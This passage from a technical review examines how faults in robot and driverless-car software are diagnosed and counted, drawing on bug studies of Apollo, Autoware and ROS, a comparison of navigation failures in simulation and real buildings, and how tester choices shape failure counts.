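HINT assumes that one module is mainly at fault, so it could mislead an engineer about the collision that involved two errors. The tests included no perception faults, and every failure appeared within five seconds of its cause. A diagnosis from a recording doesn't show that a repair would work. Zheng and colleagues knew the right answers because they kept only cases in which the corrected software passed and the faulty version failed.

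A robot can also collect evidence by moving. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts the results of a space robot's vision checks under each possible fault, then chooses the movement that best separates the possibilities. For example, a camera that finds few landmarks may be damaged or pointing at a blank surface, and turning the robot would help to tell which. This method also assumes only one fault at a time.

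People don't always agree on a cause even when they know the fix. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* used a team of language-model agents to investigate 12 past incidents involving driverless mining trucks. The agents listed the faulty file among their top three suggestions in ten cases. Two experts compared the agents' explanations with the known fix. The first expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the second did so in four. In three cases the agents had found the right file, but neither expert accepted their explanation.

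### The bugs that developers fixed

An adversary can find only defects that affect a robot while it is running, but developers' records also include other defects. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in the driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Algorithm errors caused 139 of them, and configuration errors caused 136. More than half of the configuration bugs stopped the software from being built or installed, so no driving test would have found them.

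Of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, 90 were in planning. Of all 499 bugs, only eight were in prediction and four in control, but MoDitector found more failures in prediction than in any other module. MoDitector tested a different driving system, and it counted failures rather than recorded bugs. A neural network can wrongly predict where a car will go even if its code is correct, and developers who retrain it may never record a bug.

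Bug records also depend on where developers look. Apollo had 100 of the 140 driving bugs, but Garcia and colleagues warn that its developers may have paid more attention to driving than Autoware's did.

Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in seven systems built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), including a small mobile robot, a service robot and software for industrial arms. They found that failures typically spread across several components, but 141 of 219 fixes changed only one file, and more than half changed 12 lines or fewer. In one case, a wrong parameter name made a robot report its position (*x*, *y*, *z*) as (*x*, *x*, *x*). An error like that can affect every component that uses the position, but an engineer can fix it in one place.

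A fault in the code is distinct from the first failure it causes in the software and from the eventual failure of the robot. The same fault can make the robot fail in different ways. If a component publishes the wrong speed, the robot may turn the wrong way, or it may stop responding if another component rejects the value.

These systems were mostly drivers, libraries and other low-level software, and Timperley and colleagues do not claim that the systems represent robots in general. Planning algorithms may be harder to repair. In Garcia and colleagues' study, fixing a faulty algorithm took 104 lines of code on average.

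*An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) found 364 interaction bugs, which are faults in how parts of a robot work with each other, the hardware or the surroundings. It analysed 121 of them and concluded that dividing a robot into modules makes configuration and timing harder to manage. The study looked only for interaction bugs, so it can't show what share of all bugs they make up. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that developers of Apollo and Autoware often corrected how data moved through the code, and that these corrections fixed many different symptoms.

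### Different causes in simulation and in real buildings

*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same navigation software in real buildings and in simulation. The robot looks for a numbered room in an unfamiliar building by reading signs and asking people for directions. It found the room in 7 of 12 trials in two university buildings and in 8 of 14 trials in a simulated hospital. The researchers listed up to three causes for each failure.

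| Cause | Real buildings | Simulated hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection | 33% | 21% |
| Missed detection | 27% | 21% |
| Faulty reasoning | 20% | 7% |
| Wrong information from a person | 13% | 0% |
| Localisation and mapping | 7% | 14% |
| Planner or controller | 0% | 29% |

Wrong detections were the most common cause of failure in the real buildings, where the robot often mistook posters for signs or room labels. In simulation, the most common cause was the planner or controller, because narrow corridors and obstacles made it hard to find a path. But the two kinds of detection error together made up 43 per cent of the causes in simulation, so perception was arguably the main problem in both settings.

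With only five real failures and six simulated ones, the exact ranking means little. The simulated percentages add up to only 93, so one cause seems to be missing. The difference may be due as much to the buildings as to the simulation.

A simulator can't reveal a cause of failure that its designers left out. The figure for failures caused by wrong information from people is zero, but the simulated people gave only answers that the researchers had written in advance, whereas real people could say anything. Huck and colleagues' test of the factory robot also gave the controller the worker's true position, so errors in camera tracking could not have caused any of the collisions.

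The simulator can also cause failures. *DriveFuzz* (2022) traced the failures it found to 34 bugs, three of which were in the CARLA simulator. An engineer who looked only at the crashes might have blamed the driving software for those three too.

Defects found by reading the code are more likely to carry over to the real robot than the percentages of failures attributed to each cause. The faulty filter in Apollo is wrong in any setting, although a simulation can't show how often it would affect driving on the road. The 29 per cent of failures attributed to planning depends on the corridors, sensors and simulated people used in the tests.

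### Four explanations

Errors passing between modules explain how a defect affects the robot's movement better than they explain where the defect came from. Many failures involve more than one module, as the trials that preceded MoDitector showed, but most module errors do no harm. The fixes that Timperley and colleagues studied also suggest that the defect is often in one place even when its effects are widespread.

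An important exception is a failure in which every module works correctly. For example, the robot arm averaged two safe commands into an unsafe one because the rule for combining them was defective.

Some robots fail because they make wrong assumptions about people. The car that Koren and colleagues tested ignored pedestrians until they left the pavement, and the arm that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested assumed that a user reaching past a bottle was reaching for it. These are clear design mistakes, but they may be over-represented because many of these tests mainly let the adversary change how a person moves. In most of the failures that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo's planner, the car got stuck or didn't finish a task. Some of these failures, such as refusing to change between widely spaced lanes, had nothing to do with how anyone behaved.

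Some robots fail because their training left out conditions that they meet in the tests. The best evidence comes from a legged robot that researchers deliberately trained without sideways pushes, and that an adversary then toppled from the side. Because the researchers had created the gap themselves, they knew why the robot fell. In other cases, engineers infer a gap because retraining fixed the failure. This is weaker evidence, since extra training may make a controller more cautious or more stable in general. Training on the right range of push strengths may also not be enough. An adversary toppled another robot with pushes no stronger than those in its training, probably by using a sequence of pushes that the training had not included. There are far too many possible sequences to train on them all.

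**Gaps in safety coverage.** The worker who stepped between the factory robot's two scanner fields was in a gap in its safety coverage. The gap explains why nothing stopped the collision, but the robot must also have been on a course to hit someone. Both learned adversaries found slightly more kinds of collision with the wider scanner field than with the narrower one, although collisions may still have been rarer with the wider field. More protection can also replace one failure with another, as when safety stops kept the inspection robot from finishing many of its courses.

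Gaps in safety coverage are probably the easiest cause to confirm, because an engineer can measure a scanner's field on the real robot. There is good evidence of wrong assumptions about people in individual cases, but these tests can't show how common such assumptions are. Only the learned parts of a robot can have gaps in training.

Several of the defects that researchers traced to the code also involve a fixed number. LAV braked at a fixed probability, Apollo refused to change lanes beyond a fixed distance, and the robot arm's estimate of the user's goal changed abruptly at a fixed distance from a bottle. Each number worked in ordinary situations but failed in an unusual one. Defects of this kind may be easier to find than others, particularly for a method such as ROCAS that searches through settings.

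### Why failure counts depend on the tester

Studies differ on which part of a robot fails most. The table also includes OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that runs on many car models. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 OpenPilot bugs.

| Source | What it counts | Most common | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Bugs fixed in Apollo and Autoware | Planning, 27% | Perception, 17% |
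| *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* | Bugs in OpenPilot | Connection to the car, 31% | Planning and control, 26% |
| MoDitector | Single-module failures in Pylot | Prediction, 35% | Planning, 33% |
| Chandaka and colleagues | Causes of failure in real buildings | Detection, 60% | Reasoning, 20% |

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the systems. But the number of failures a test attributes to a module is roughly

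runs that challenge the module × chance that it makes an error × chance that the error makes the robot fail × chance that the oracle blames the right module.

The tester chooses how often each condition is tested and strongly affects how many errors the oracle recognises. Suppose an adversary runs 300 tests in which another car cuts in and 100 in fog. The prediction module makes an error in 10 per cent of the cut-ins, the perception module makes one in 10 per cent of the foggy runs, and half of the errors cause a crash. The tester counts 15 prediction failures and five perception failures, although the two modules are equally reliable under the conditions that challenge them. If the tester raises the threshold for a prediction error so that the oracle recognises only a third of the prediction failures, the count becomes five each.

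How each study categorizes failures also affects its results. The OpenPilot study counts planning and control together, while Garcia and colleagues count them separately. The planner or controller comes first in Chandaka and colleagues' simulated results only because they split detection errors into two rows.
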